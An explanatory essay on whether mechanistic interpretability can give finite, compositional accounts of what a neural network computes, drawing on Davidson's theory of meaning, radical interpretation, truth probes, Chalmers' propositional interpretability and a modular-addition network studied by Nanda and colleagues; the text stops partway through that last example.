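# Can interpretability state what a neural network computes as a finite, compositional account of its outputs?

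## The question and the theory of meaning behind it

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internals of trained neural networks to explain how they produce their outputs. Its findings typically concern single pieces of a network, such as a neuron that responds to dates or one that responds to negation. A more ambitious goal is an account, meaning a finite set of statements from which a reader could derive the network's output on every input of a stated kind. The question is whether interpretability can produce accounts, and whether it can do so without giving each piece of the network its own meaning. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) worked on a similar question about human languages, and his theory of meaning is the template for such an account.

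### Networks and what researchers look for in them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input encoded as a list of numbers and computes another list as its output. During training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Nobody writes down the rule that the finished network follows, so its makers can print out every weight and still not know why one input produces a yes and another a no.

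The network computes in a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results on. A single unit in a layer is called a neuron. The values inside the network as it processes an input are its activations. They vary with the input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

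Most language models, the networks behind chatbots, are transformers. A transformer processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a separate list of activations for each position in the text. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how strongly to draw on each earlier position, then adds a correspondingly weighted mixture of information from them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head could carry the information that "keys" is plural forward to "cabinet", where the network predicts the verb.

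Interpretability research often starts with a part whose activations vary with some property of the input, such as a neuron that is active on sentences containing "not" and inactive on others. The researcher then gives that part a component label, which states its individual meaning, such as "this neuron detects negation". The researcher tests the label with an intervention, changing or replacing an activation and observing the effect on the output. If setting the neuron to zero makes the network treat "not good" like "good", the result supports the label. If the output doesn't change, the network may not use the neuron to process negation, or another part may do the same work.

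Even a long list of correct labels for a network's neurons is not enough to derive any of its outputs. Someone who knows that one neuron detects negation and another detects praise still cannot say what the network will do with "not only good but superb", because the list does not specify how the neurons' contributions combine. Davidson found the same gap in theories of language, between the meanings of words and the meaning of a sentence.

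### From meanings to truth conditions

A person who knows several thousand words and a set of grammatical rules can understand an unlimited number of sentences that nobody has uttered before. According to Ludwig (2011), in *Donald Davidson*, Davidson's 1965 argument about this ability rests on two premises. The first is that people never begin to intuit the meanings of sentences without relying on any rule, and the second is that learning each new word or rule takes some minimum amount of time. A creature with a finite life can therefore learn only finitely many basic items and must derive everything else from them. Such a language is compositional, which means that the properties of a whole expression follow from the properties of its parts and how they combine. Davidson concluded that a theory of any learnable language must show how all its sentences arise from a finite base.

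*Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson had not shown that explaining how people learn languages requires such a theory. The dispute matters less for neural networks, because we don't need an argument about learning to know that a network is finite when its weights fit in a file. Strictly speaking, that file and the instructions for running it are already a finite set of statements from which every output follows, so we have to ask for more than finiteness.

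One old answer to how the parts of a sentence produce the meaning of the whole is that every word has an object as its meaning. Davidson (1967), in *Truth and Meaning*, tried this on "Theaetetus flies". If "Theaetetus" means the man and "flies" means the property of flying, we have two objects side by side, but not yet a claim that could be true or false. If placing the words next to each other also has a meaning, the relation of having a property, we have a third object but still no claim.

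Davidson illustrates his own solution with the infinite series "Annette", "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette" and so on. Two rules determine what each term refers to. "Annette" refers to Annette, and "the father of" in front of any term refers to the father of whomever that term refers to. Neither rule assigns an object to "the father of" itself. The logician Gottlob Frege would have assigned it one, a function from people to their fathers. But using that function requires knowing that its value for a person is that person's father, which the second rule already states. Davidson objected to meanings because "they have no demonstrated use", not because they are abstract.

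For whole sentences he changed the target. One would expect a theory of meaning to yield, for each sentence *s*, a statement of the form "*s* means that *p*". The trouble is that "means that" is hard to reason with: one may replace *p* by another sentence only if the two have the same meaning, and sameness of meaning is what the theory was supposed to explain. Davidson put something plainer in its place:

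*s* is true if and only if *p*.

A statement of this form gives the sentence's truth condition, which is what must be the case for it to be true. The form comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s how to define truth for formal languages. Under his test, known as Convention T, a definition of truth is adequate only if it entails a statement of this form for every sentence of the language, with *p* translating *s*. Davidson wanted to explain meaning in terms of truth, so he could not assume translation as Tarski had when defining truth. He required only that the entailed statements be true, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains.

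### A language with one name and one verb

Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, builds a very small language to show such a theory at work. It has one name, "Asa", one verb, "runs", a prefix "Not:", and the word "and", with brackets around whatever "and" joins. That is enough for infinitely many sentences, since "Not:" and "and" apply again to anything they have already produced. Four axioms cover them all. (Philosophers shorten "if and only if" to "iff".)

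- A1. "Asa" refers to Asa.
- A2. A name followed by "runs" is a true sentence iff the thing that the name refers to runs.
- A3. "Not: S" is true iff S is not true.
- A4. "(S and T)" is true iff S is true and T is true.

S and T stand for any sentences of the language, however long. Take "Not: (Asa runs and Not: Asa runs)". The derivation goes from the outermost part of the sentence inwards and then back out:

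1. By A3, the whole sentence is true iff "(Asa runs and Not: Asa runs)" is not true.
2. By A4, "(Asa runs and Not: Asa runs)" is true iff "Asa runs" is true and "Not: Asa runs" is true.
3. By A3 again, "Not: Asa runs" is true iff "Asa runs" is not true.
4. By A2, "Asa runs" is true iff the thing that "Asa" refers to runs.
5. By A1, that thing is Asa. So "Asa runs" is true iff Asa runs.
6. With line 5 in lines 3 and 2, "(Asa runs and Not: Asa runs)" is true iff Asa runs and Asa does not run.
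7. With line 6 in line 1, the whole sentence is true iff it is not the case that Asa both runs and does not run.

The grammar of the sentence determines which axiom to use at each step, so the derivation takes no ingenuity. Williams calls such a derivation canonical. Without this restriction, ordinary logic would let someone add "and everything is identical to itself" to the right-hand side of line 5. The addition is true and doesn't affect whether line 5 is true, but it doesn't come from the axioms for the words in the sentence.

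The result in line 7 looks trivial, and so does "'Asa runs' is true iff Asa runs". Davidson readily granted that his theory tells nobody anything new about when a given sentence is true. It connects truth conditions that people already know with words that play the same role in every sentence where they occur. Similarly, anyone can find a network's output on a given input by running it, so an account that only derives that output adds nothing. An account can add something by showing how the output follows from parts that recur from input to input.

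In a language this small, a theory of words needs more axioms than a theory of whole sentences. A single axiom, "'Asa runs' is true iff Asa runs", could replace A1 and A2, and the theory would no longer use the notion of reference. With a larger vocabulary, the theory of words becomes the shorter one. Williams considers ten names and ten verbs, which make 100 simple sentences, such as "Asa runs", "Asa walks" and "Beth runs". A theory of whole simple sentences needs an axiom for each, plus A3 and A4 for "Not:" and "and", for a total of 102. A theory of words needs ten axioms for the names, ten for the verbs and the same two for "Not:" and "and", for a total of 22.

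With *m* names and *n* verbs, one theory has *m* × *n* + 2 axioms and the other has *m* + *n* + 2. Both have six axioms when there are two names and two verbs, but with a thousand of each, the first has 1,000,002 and the second has 2,002. Both theories are still finite, and both give a correct truth condition for every sentence of the language. Davidson's requirements so far do not rule out the longer theory.

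The two theories differ in how a speaker would forget or learn sentences. Under the compositional theory, someone who forgets what "Asa" refers to loses ten simple sentences at once, and someone who learns an eleventh name gains ten. Under the theory of whole sentences, a speaker would lose or gain each sentence separately. Human speakers tend to follow the first pattern, and the philosopher Gareth Evans took this as evidence about what they tacitly know.

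### Testing statements about words through sentences

We cannot tell whether A1 is right by looking at a name and its bearer, because we cannot observe reference that way. Some philosophers hoped to identify reference with a causal connection between uses of the name and the thing named, and then to build up the truth conditions of sentences from it. Davidson thought this "building-block" approach would work if anyone could carry out its first step, but he doubted that anyone could. Williams sympathises with this doubt, because a causal account is hard enough to give for names of people and furniture, and the approach also needs one for numbers and for words like "every" and "and".

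To test the axioms, Davidson imagined a radical interpreter, someone who arrives among speakers with no dictionary and no knowledge of what they believe. On Ludwig's description, the interpreter first finds out which sentences the speakers hold true and when, which is possible without knowing what the sentences mean. Some of these attitudes vary with the surroundings. For example, people accept "Asa runs" when Asa is running and reject it when she stops. The interpreter then assumes that speakers are largely rational and mostly right about their surroundings. This assumption, which Davidson called the principle of charity, allows the interpreter to treat the circumstances in which people accept a sentence as a first guess at its truth condition. The interpreter then looks for axioms that yield these guesses and uses them to make predictions about further sentences. When a prediction fails,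 the interpreter may revise an axiom or decide that the speaker made a mistake, whichever makes better sense of the whole.

Suppose an interpreter proposes that "Asa" refers to Beth and keeps the axiom for "runs" unchanged. The theory now implies that "Asa runs" is true if and only if Beth runs. If speakers accept that sentence when Asa is running and Beth is sitting, the theory is refuted. Evidence about sentences can therefore rule out claims about words. But it tests the axiom for "Asa" only together with the axiom for "runs", and some reinterpretations change both axioms without changing any sentence's truth conditions.

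This is the background to a remark from Davidson's 1977 paper on reference, which Williams uses as the epigraph to his own paper. Davidson says that reference is a construct of the theory, and that its "function is exhausted in stating the truth-conditions for sentences". A1 is justified because it helps to produce the right line 5 and the right line 7. Once the theory gives the right truth-conditions for sentences, there is no further question whether A1 captures what reference really is, and no separate evidence could support or refute it.

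Davidson compared reference with the unobservable particles of physics, but Williams thinks the comparison fails. Physicists posited atoms to explain heat, then used them to make surprising predictions in a quite different area, the jitter of small particles in a fluid. Reference seems to be useful only for explaining truth conditions, which makes it doubtful that it explains them in the sense in which atoms explain heat. It may have a second use in conversation. Someone describing the seating at a meeting can point at a chair and say just "Ada", and the listeners learn who sits there. If the name is used here outside any sentence, reference does something that truth conditions do not cover, but the example fails if the speaker has said a full sentence and left the words "sits here" unpronounced. Linguists disagree about this empirical question.

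A more serious worry is that a derived statement can be true without giving the sentence's meaning. For example, "'Snow is white' is true iff grass is green" is true, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson first answered that no theory could produce this statement in isolation, because a theory must derive the truth conditions of all sentences from the same axioms. Those sentences include ones such as "That is white", which people use while pointing at things. A theory that mixed up white and green would give the wrong truth conditions for "That is white" when somebody pointed at snow.

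That answer is not sufficient. Ludwig reports an objection that critics raised in 1976. Suppose we add a clause to the axiom for "sleeps", so that "Marie sleeps" is true iff Marie is sleeping and the earth moves. Because the earth does move, every derived statement stays true. The theory also keeps its structure, and pointing at things does not expose the extra clause. Davidson also required the statements to hold as laws, which means that they must give the right result in circumstances that have not come about. This rules out the clause about the earth, since the statement would give the wrong result if Marie were asleep and the earth were still. But it does not rule out adding "2 + 2 = 4", which is true in all circumstances, so Ludwig concludes that lawlikeness is not sufficient either. An account of a network could likewise include a condition that every input in the domain happens to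 meet and that has no bearing on the output.

### Three things that "no meanings for parts" can mean

The idea of doing without meanings for parts has by now appeared in three forms, and Davidson held only two of them.

First, no part of a sentence has an object as its meaning. A2 covers "runs" without mentioning a property of running or a function. "Asa" does refer to an object, but that object is a person, not a meaning. A follower of Frege would instead say that "runs" refers to the function that maps a thing to True iff it runs, and would add an axiom for combining a name with a predicate. This separates what the verb contributes from what putting it next to a name contributes, while A2 states both at once. Williams leaves open whether a semantics for natural language needs this separation, but notes a reason to want it. Languages seem to share a few general ways of combining expressions,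 and axioms like A2 hide them by building the combination into each verb. Davidson showed that his example doesn't need objects as meanings, but it is less clear whether a full theory of English can do without them.

The 1977 claim about reference is that a theory may contain statements about parts, but only evidence about wholes bears on them. This claim does not depend on rejecting meaning-objects. A follower of Frege could accept it and treat the function for "runs" as a construct judged only by whether the theory is right about whole sentences. Conversely, someone could reject meaning-objects and still want independent evidence for A2, perhaps from studies of the brain.

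The most radical version drops statements about parts. The theory with 102 axioms comes close, since it has axioms for whole simple sentences and for joining sentences, but none for individual names or verbs. It has a drawback, but it works as long as the language contains nothing like the word "something".

If we add the word "something" to the language, "Something runs" ought to be true iff something runs. The theory of whole sentences has truth conditions for "Asa runs", "Beth runs" and the eight others. It would be wrong to make "Something runs" true only when at least one of those ten is, because the only runner might be a stray dog that nobody has named. All ten sentences would then be false, and "Something runs" would be true. The theory therefore needs an axiom about the word "runs" that settles which things it applies to, whether or not they have names.

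A new axiom for "Something runs" as a whole, and another for each of the other verbs, would fix the theory only until the language acquires a verb like "loves", which takes two terms. The language then contains "Something loves something", "Something loves something that loves something", and so on without end. Each of these sentences has a different truth condition, so no finite list of axioms for whole sentences can cover them all.

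Tarski's remedy was the notion of satisfaction. A thing satisfies "*x* runs" iff it runs, named or not. For "*x* loves *y*" one needs two things in order, and longer phrases need more, so Tarski defined satisfaction for sequences, which Glanzberg, in *The Concept of Truth*, describes as assignments of values to variables. The rules for the quantified language then run as follows:

- An assignment satisfies "*x* loves *y*" iff the thing it gives to *x* loves the thing it gives to *y*.
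- It satisfies "for some *y*, F" iff F holds for at least one assignment that differs from it, if at all, only in what it gives to *y*.
- The rules for "Not:" and "and" stay as they were, with "satisfies" in place of "is true".

A complete sentence has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it or none does. It is true if every assignment satisfies it. It follows from the rules in two steps that "for some *x*, for some *y*, *x* loves *y*" is true iff something loves something.

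Williams calls statements about parts only "prima facie" ineliminable at this stage, and there are rivals to Tarski's treatment of quantifiers. But a theory that avoided satisfaction would need some other way to introduce the things that "runs" and "loves" apply to. Davidson treats satisfaction as he treats reference, as a construct for deriving truth conditions that has no evidence of its own. On his view, a theory of meaning includes many statements about words but posits no objects as their meanings, and we test all of these statements through sentences.

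In 1967 it was an open question how much of English such a theory could cover. Davidson listed adverbs, sentences about belief, questions, commands and a good deal else as unsolved. One of his examples, "Bardot is a good actress", does not mean that Bardot is good and an actress. Treating "good actress" as a single unstructured predicate would lose what it has in common with "good mother", and would also require infinitely many axioms, because there is no end to such phrases. Davidson still thought it reasonable to begin with a fragment of a language.

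### Input parts and network parts

Davidson wrote about speakers, and no work seems to apply his full theory to neural networks, so the comparison needs its own justification. It also depends on what counts as a part. In Davidson's theory the parts are words, and the speaker's brain plays no role. A network has both input parts, which are the tokens or symbols that make up an input, and network parts, which are the layers, heads and neurons that process it. Interpretability researchers usually mean network parts when they talk about parts, but the counterpart of a word like "Asa" is a token.

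A small network might read two numbers between 00 and 99, such as 37 and 48, and output the last digit of their sum, here 5. An account on Davidson's pattern might have ten axioms for the digit symbols ("7" stands for seven, and so on) and one rule: the output is the last digit of the sum of the numbers that the two final digits stand for. These eleven statements yield the output for all 10,000 possible inputs without mentioning any neurons. An account's domain is the set of inputs for which it is claimed to hold, here the 10,000 pairs, and corresponds to Davidson's fragment of a language. A component label such as "this neuron is active when the final digits add up to more than nine" may be true, but it belongs to a different kind of theory, and the derivation does not need it.

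An account could also list the 10,000 pairs one by one and say nothing about the parts of the input. The argument from quantifiers does not rule this out, because it depended on a dog without a name, and in this task everything that matters to the answer is a symbol in the input. For a finite domain like this one, the objection to the list is that it is longer and doesn't show the structure, as with the 102 axioms compared with 22. The argument from quantifiers is stronger, and it applies when an account must cover inputs of unlimited length with endlessly many different conditions, or when the right answer depends on things in the world that the input does not name.

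Network parts raise a difficulty that Davidson did not face. His interpreter had sentences, speakers and surroundings to go on, and he held that nothing further could settle what words refer to. A researcher can record any activation inside a network and intervene on it. In this respect neurons are more like atoms than like reference, because researchers can measure them whether or not any account mentions them. Letting only outputs decide between accounts of a network is therefore a choice. It may be a good one for some purposes, but researchers need reasons other than Davidson's to make it.

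The last adjustment is about truth. A truth condition concerns a sentence and the world, so people who accept a false sentence are mistaken. For a network, we need to distinguish two conditions. The output condition is what must hold of an input for the network to give a particular output. The correctness condition is what must hold of an input and an output for the output to be right by the standard of the task. Suppose that, because of a gap in its training examples, the adding network outputs 0 whenever the first number is 99. For 99 and 48, it outputs 0 when the right answer is 7. Addition matches the network on 9,910 of the 10,000 inputs, and an interpreter who followed the principle of charity would say that the network adds and treat the other 90 outputs as errors. But an account that gives only the rule for addition states the correctness condition, and gets the output condition wrong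 on those 90 inputs.

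## Choosing which outputs to explain and what makes them correct

For the adding network that outputs 0 whenever the first number is 99, the output condition and the correctness condition differ on 90 inputs. When a network outputs sentences, those sentences also have truth conditions. The three kinds of condition are easy to confuse because each is stated using "if and only if".

### Three conditionals

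Take a language model that translates French into English. A user enters "La lune est en fromage", and the model outputs "The moon is made of cheese". Three statements might hold here:

- Correctness condition: an output is correct iff it is an English translation of the French input.
- Output condition: the model outputs "The moon is made of cheese" iff the input is "La lune est en fromage" or "La lune est faite de fromage".
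- Truth condition: "The moon is made of cheese" is true iff the moon is made of cheese.

The translation is correct although the sentence is false. "The moon is made of rock" would have been a wrong translation, even though it is true. In other tasks an output is correct because it is true, as when a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "The capital of Australia is Canberra". An adding network's output, such as 85, is not a sentence and has no truth condition, but combining it with the input gives an equation, "37 + 48 = 85", which is true exactly when the output is correct.

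An account must entail output conditions, since its purpose is to let a reader derive what the network does. A correctness condition alone describes only the task. The rule for addition is the same for a trained network, a network with random weights and a pocket calculator. To predict the network's outputs from that rule, a reader has to add the premise that the network is always right, and that premise is the reader's only claim about the network. Similarly, the truth condition of "The moon is made of cheese" depends on English and would be the same if no model ever produced the sentence.

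The account can still include the correctness condition as a separate statement. A reader can then combine it with the output condition to derive where the network goes wrong. The account needs truth conditions only for tasks whose outputs are judged by whether they are true.

### What to do with mistakes

Suppose a network reads two numbers from 00 to 99 and should output the last two digits of their sum, but it never carries a 1 from the final digits. For 37 and 41 it correctly outputs 78, but for 37 and 48 it outputs 75 instead of 85. Of the 100 pairs of final digits, 45 require a carry, so the network is wrong on 4,500 of the 10,000 possible inputs.

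One could keep the rule for addition and list the 4,500 exceptions with their outputs. This gives the right output condition for every pair, but a reader who sees that 37 and 48 give 75 cannot work out from that entry what 37 and 49 give. Listing works better when the errors are few and have nothing in common, for example if the network output 12 for 08 and 61 and was right for every other pair.

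The network's errors are not noise, because it gets every pair without a carry right and every pair with a carry wrong. Saying that it adds correctly 55% of the time is accurate if all pairs are equally likely, but it doesn't give the output for any particular pair, and it suggests that the errors are random. Noise is the right description when the same input can produce different outputs. Chatbots, for example, often pick each token at random according to probabilities that the model computes. An account can then state how likely each answer is, or it can treat the computed probabilities as the output to explain, which leaves no randomness. Sometimes researchers call errors noise only because they haven't found a pattern, and their account should then state what share of the outputs it fails to derive.

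The errors of this network are evidence for a different rule. Let the first number have the digits *a* and *b*, and the second *c* and *d*. The network outputs the digits *x* and *y* iff

*x* is the last digit of *a* + *c*, and *y* is the last digit of *b* + *d*.

For 37 and 48, 3 + 4 gives 7, and 7 + 8 gives 15, whose last digit is 5. This single rule covers all 10,000 pairs, including the ones that the network gets right. The correctness condition differs from it in one place. Let *k* be 1 if *b* + *d* is at least ten, and 0 otherwise. The output is correct iff

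*x* is the last digit of *a* + *c* + *k*, and *y* is the last digit of *b* + *d*.

The two conditions select the same output exactly when *k* is 0. A reader can therefore derive, without running the network, that it is right if and only if the final digits add up to less than ten.

The network may be adding badly or performing carry-free addition perfectly. We can't tell which from its outputs, because the output condition is the same under both descriptions. The training examples may not help either, since both operations fit every example if none involves a carry. In that case, the standard of correctness has to come from the people who built the network or those who use it, and an account should state whose standard it applies.

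### Choosing the domain

A researcher could also eliminate the errors by restricting the addition rule to the 5,500 pairs without a carry. The restricted claim is true and may be useful to someone who needs only those sums. But choosing the domain after seeing where a rule fails can make almost any rule look perfect, so researchers should choose the domain before they test the rule.

If the domain is a finite table, such as the 10,000 pairs, requiring an account to be finite excludes nothing, because the table itself is finite. Requiring it to be systematic does exclude some accounts, because a systematic account uses the same statement about a symbol wherever the symbol occurs. For example, the 7 in 37 must contribute to the output for 37 and 48 in the same way as it does for 37 and 41.

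No list can cover all the strings of a grammar, just as none can cover all the sentences that "Not:" can build from "Asa runs", so a finite account needs rules that apply to their own results. But a transformer accepts only a limited number of tokens, and computers store activations with limited precision, so a claim about all strings is either about an idealised network or false beyond some length. It is better to state a maximum length. The domain is then finite, but still too large to list in a table, because ten symbols give more than 10²⁰ strings of up to 20 symbols.

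No agreed grammar settles which strings of natural text belong to the domain, so a researcher instead specifies a distribution, meaning how likely each text is to occur, usually by sampling from a large collection of documents. Claims about the account are then stated as proportions, such as "it derives the model's output on 90% of texts drawn from this collection". The proportion depends heavily on the collection. The rule for addition correctly predicts the output of the network that drops carries on 55% of pairs drawn evenly from all 10,000, but on 99% of a set of sums in which only one in a hundred needs a carry. To count as finite and systematic here, an account must derive outputs for previously unseen texts from statements about words that hold beyond the sentences used to find them.

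Explaining a language model also requires choosing what counts as its output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and low ones to "banana" and "aardvark". An account might derive the probability of every token, only the most likely token, or only whether "Louisiana" is more likely than "Texas". The last is easiest to derive, but a reader learns least from it.

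### Evidence about speakers

A researcher who studies an adding network can read its output and check it against arithmetic. Davidson's radical interpreter cannot do the same with sentences in an unknown language. Davidson developed the interpreter's method from a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. Quine, in which a rabbit runs past and a speaker calls out "Gavagai!". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the interpreter's reasoning in three steps:

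1. A speaker holds "Gavagai!" true on Saturday at noon, when a rabbit is visible to him.
2. After many such observations, the interpreter concludes that speakers of the language hold "Gavagai!" true at a time iff a rabbit is visible to them at that time.
3. The interpreter infers that "Gavagai!", when someone speaks it at a time, is true iff a rabbit is visible to the speaker at that time.

Line 2 corresponds to an output condition, because it describes when people respond in a certain way, whether or not they are right. Line 3 gives a truth condition. The observations do not require the step from line 2 to line 3. The sentence might mean that a forest spirit is near, and the speakers might believe that rabbits always accompany the spirit. They would then hold the sentence true on exactly the same occasions, and would be wrong each time if there are no spirits.

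Whether people hold a sentence true depends on both what it means and what they believe. Davidson therefore argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that a theory must interpret speakers' utterances and specify some of their beliefs at the same time.

The interpreter separates belief from meaning by using the two halves of the principle of charity, coherence and correspondence. Coherence is the assumption that speakers reason logically, so if they reject a sentence whenever they accept the same sentence with a certain prefix, the prefix may mean "not". Correspondence is the assumption that speakers believe what the interpreter would believe in their position. It applies most directly to sentences about things in plain view, such as the rabbit.

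The principle of charity allows an interpreter to conclude that a speaker is wrong, since it does not require as much agreement as possible. An interpreter who knows that a man's watch has stopped should take his "It is noon" as a false statement about the time, not a true statement about something else. The same reasoning favours reading the network's 75 as a wrong answer where 85 was correct, produced by leaving out the carry. All 4,500 errors then have one explanation, and the digits keep their usual meanings.

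Davidson went further and claimed that there are no facts about meaning beyond what this evidence determines. Gross (2012) explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that, on this view, two theories capture the facts equally well if all the interpreter's evidence supports them equally, even if they give the same sentence different truth conditions. Gross suggests that psycholinguistics and neuroscience may challenge this view, because they supply evidence that neither an interpreter nor the speaker has. Such evidence is far easier to get from a neural network than from a brain.

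### What could stand in for holding true

The model's answer when asked whether a sentence is true would be a simple but imperfect stand-in, because the answer may change with the wording of the question. A model can also produce false sentences because a user asked for a fairy tale.

Economists can pay people to report their probabilities honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the Brier score, under which someone who announces the probability *x* for a claim receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. If the person actually believes the claim has probability *p*, the expected payment is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*x* − *p*)² dollars, which is highest when they honestly announce *p*. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models showed too little behaviour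 for radical interpretation to work, but they were writing in 2024 about models that did little except produce text. Models that now carry out long tasks with software give an interpreter more behaviour to work with, though payment remains a problem.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a tag that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a degree of confidence. Such a tag counts as belief-like to the extent that it is accurate, is logically coherent, works the same way across subjects and affects the model's output.

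Researchers look for such tags with probes. A probe is a small separate program that takes activations from the model and classifies them, here as belonging to a true or a false statement. Most use a weighted sum of the activations, and the list of weights defines a "truth direction". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models, on statements about cities and on arithmetic. In the 32-layer model they examined most closely, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia" almost exactly backwards, rating true ones as false and false ones as true. In the middle layers they handled both kinds well.

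An interpreter who relied on the early-layer probes to tell what the model represents as true would conclude that it had most negated facts wrong. Poulis and colleagues think these probes may be detecting surface features of the sentences, and that the model has not yet computed which statements are true. Even in later layers, truth directions were less reliable for arithmetic with several steps and for counting how many of five cities are in Germany. Explicitly instructing the model to judge correctness also changed these directions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) is more favourable, reporting that probes trained on simple statements also work on question answering and that more capable models represent truth more consistently under negation. Poulis and colleagues tested four models with at most about nine billion weights each, so their results may understate what stronger models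 do.

Poulis and colleagues label the training statements by whether they are true, not by whether the model accepts them, so even a perfect score would not show that a probe detects what the model holds true. Someone who reads the result as a measure of belief assumes that the model is right about Paris and about 37 + 15, which is the correspondence half of charity. When the probe later marks a true statement as false, either the model has a false belief or the probe has failed. To decide which, we must look at many sentences at once, as must the interpreter among the speakers of "Gavagai!"

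Evidence about how a model draws inferences would depend less on knowing the facts. *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) adapts radical interpretation to arguments written by people. The method translates the sentences into formal logic, uses a theorem prover to check whether the whole argument is valid, and revises the translations that make it invalid. One could try the same with a language model by recording which conclusions it draws from which premises. This would rely on the coherence half of charity, so it would fail for a model that reasons badly.

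### Beliefs and goals as the target

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that interpretability should instead find a system's propositional attitudes, meaning its beliefs, its goals and the probabilities it assigns to claims about the world. Knowing which concepts are active isn't enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system whose goal is to kill humans and in one whose goal is to avoid killing them. Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system that represents that a war has broken out may believe it or aim for it.

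Chalmers traces the project back to the 1970s. On his reading, Davidson's interpreter must work from behaviour alone, though this is slightly rough, since Davidson's evidence includes holding a sentence true, which is already an attitude. David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, later called this statement of the problem unduly individualistic, because it would suit only a Karl who was the one being of his kind. Chalmers adds a version for AI, "computational interpretation", which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, together with relevant facts about its environment. Lewis only imagined having the physical facts about Karl, but researchers can have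 nearly all the computational facts about a network.

His concrete challenge is "thought logging", building a second system that records the first system's attitudes over time. In his example, a chess program's log contains the goal of winning, the judgement with credence 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. Ideally, the log would also show which attitudes were reasons for others and which mechanisms produced them.

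A thought log is not an account in the sense used here, because deriving the move from it takes a further principle, such as that the system does what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Chalmers grants that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict better, but argues that attitudes offer reasons and generalisations that the algorithmic explanation may miss. He also suggests that a system which stably gives the same wrong answer has a false belief, and that one whose answer changes with the prompt has no definite belief. On this view, the network that outputs 75 for 37 and 48 every time might believe that the sum ends in 75, and a log could contain 4,500 such beliefs without the rule that produces them.

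Chalmers concedes several difficulties:

- A system may have infinitely many attitudes. If it believes *p*, it arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He would restrict the log to attitudes that are active at the time, or to the most significant ones.
- According to most theories of mental content, what an attitude is about depends partly on the environment. A system represents water only if it has the right connection to water, so its computational states are not enough. He suggests adding facts about the environment, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here".
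- No complete theory specifies which computational states amount to which attitudes. Some theories look at what a state correlates with and others at what it causes, and neither approach seems sufficient alone.

Present methods also fall short of his goal. A probe usually detects a single proposition that researchers chose in advance, and to train the probe they need to know when that proposition is true. Sparse autoencoders, networks that re-describe activations as a small number of active features, can find concepts nobody was looking for, but they mostly do not show how those concepts combine into propositions. A model's written chain of thought already consists of sentences, but it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer.

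The most nearly compositional method Chalmers describes is a 2024 probe for small invented worlds. It finds names and countries separately, then determines which name the model has bound to which country to recover propositions such as that Greg lives in Italy. Chalmers calls this suggestive but "far from open-ended".

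## Writing the account: a network that adds numbers

The adding networks in the examples so far were invented. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a real one and worked out how it adds, in enough detail for someone to write an account of it. Their network adds modulo 113, meaning it outputs the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, like adding on a clock with hours numbered 0 to 112. For 100 and 50, it should output 37, because 150 is 113 plus 37.

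### Training the network

The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, such as "100", "50" and "=". At the position of "=" it computes a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers, and the answer with the highest logit is its output. Each number is a single token with nothing to show its place in the order, so the network has to learn from examples that 100 comes after 99.

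There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,800 pairs, and tested it on the rest. It soon got nearly all the training pairs right but did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training set, its test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking, and the study set out to explain it. Grokking depended on weight decay, a constant pressure towards smaller weights. Without weight decay or a similar restraint, the networks memorised the training pairs but never learned to handle the test pairs.

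### How the algorithm came to light

The network stores a list of 128 numbers for each token, called its embedding. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence down into sine and cosine waves, to examine how these numbers change from token 0 to token 112. The frequency of a wave is the number of cycles it makes over 113 steps. A sequence without a pattern would need waves at all 56 frequencies. The embeddings used only six, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

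Waves suit this task because they repeat. A wave that completes a whole number of cycles every 113 steps has the same value at 150 as at 37, so a network that works with such waves gets the remainder without dividing.

The researchers then worked backwards from the output. The weights that turn the neurons' activations into logits were, to within 0.55%, a combination of ten waves over the possible answers, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Therefore, only ten weighted sums of the 512 activations matter much to the output. Across all inputs, the cosine or sine of an angle proportional to *a* + *b* explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in each sum.

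It remained to explain how the network gets from waves in *a* and waves in *b* to waves in *a* + *b*. The school formulas for this require multiplication, whereas much of what a network does is weighted addition:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

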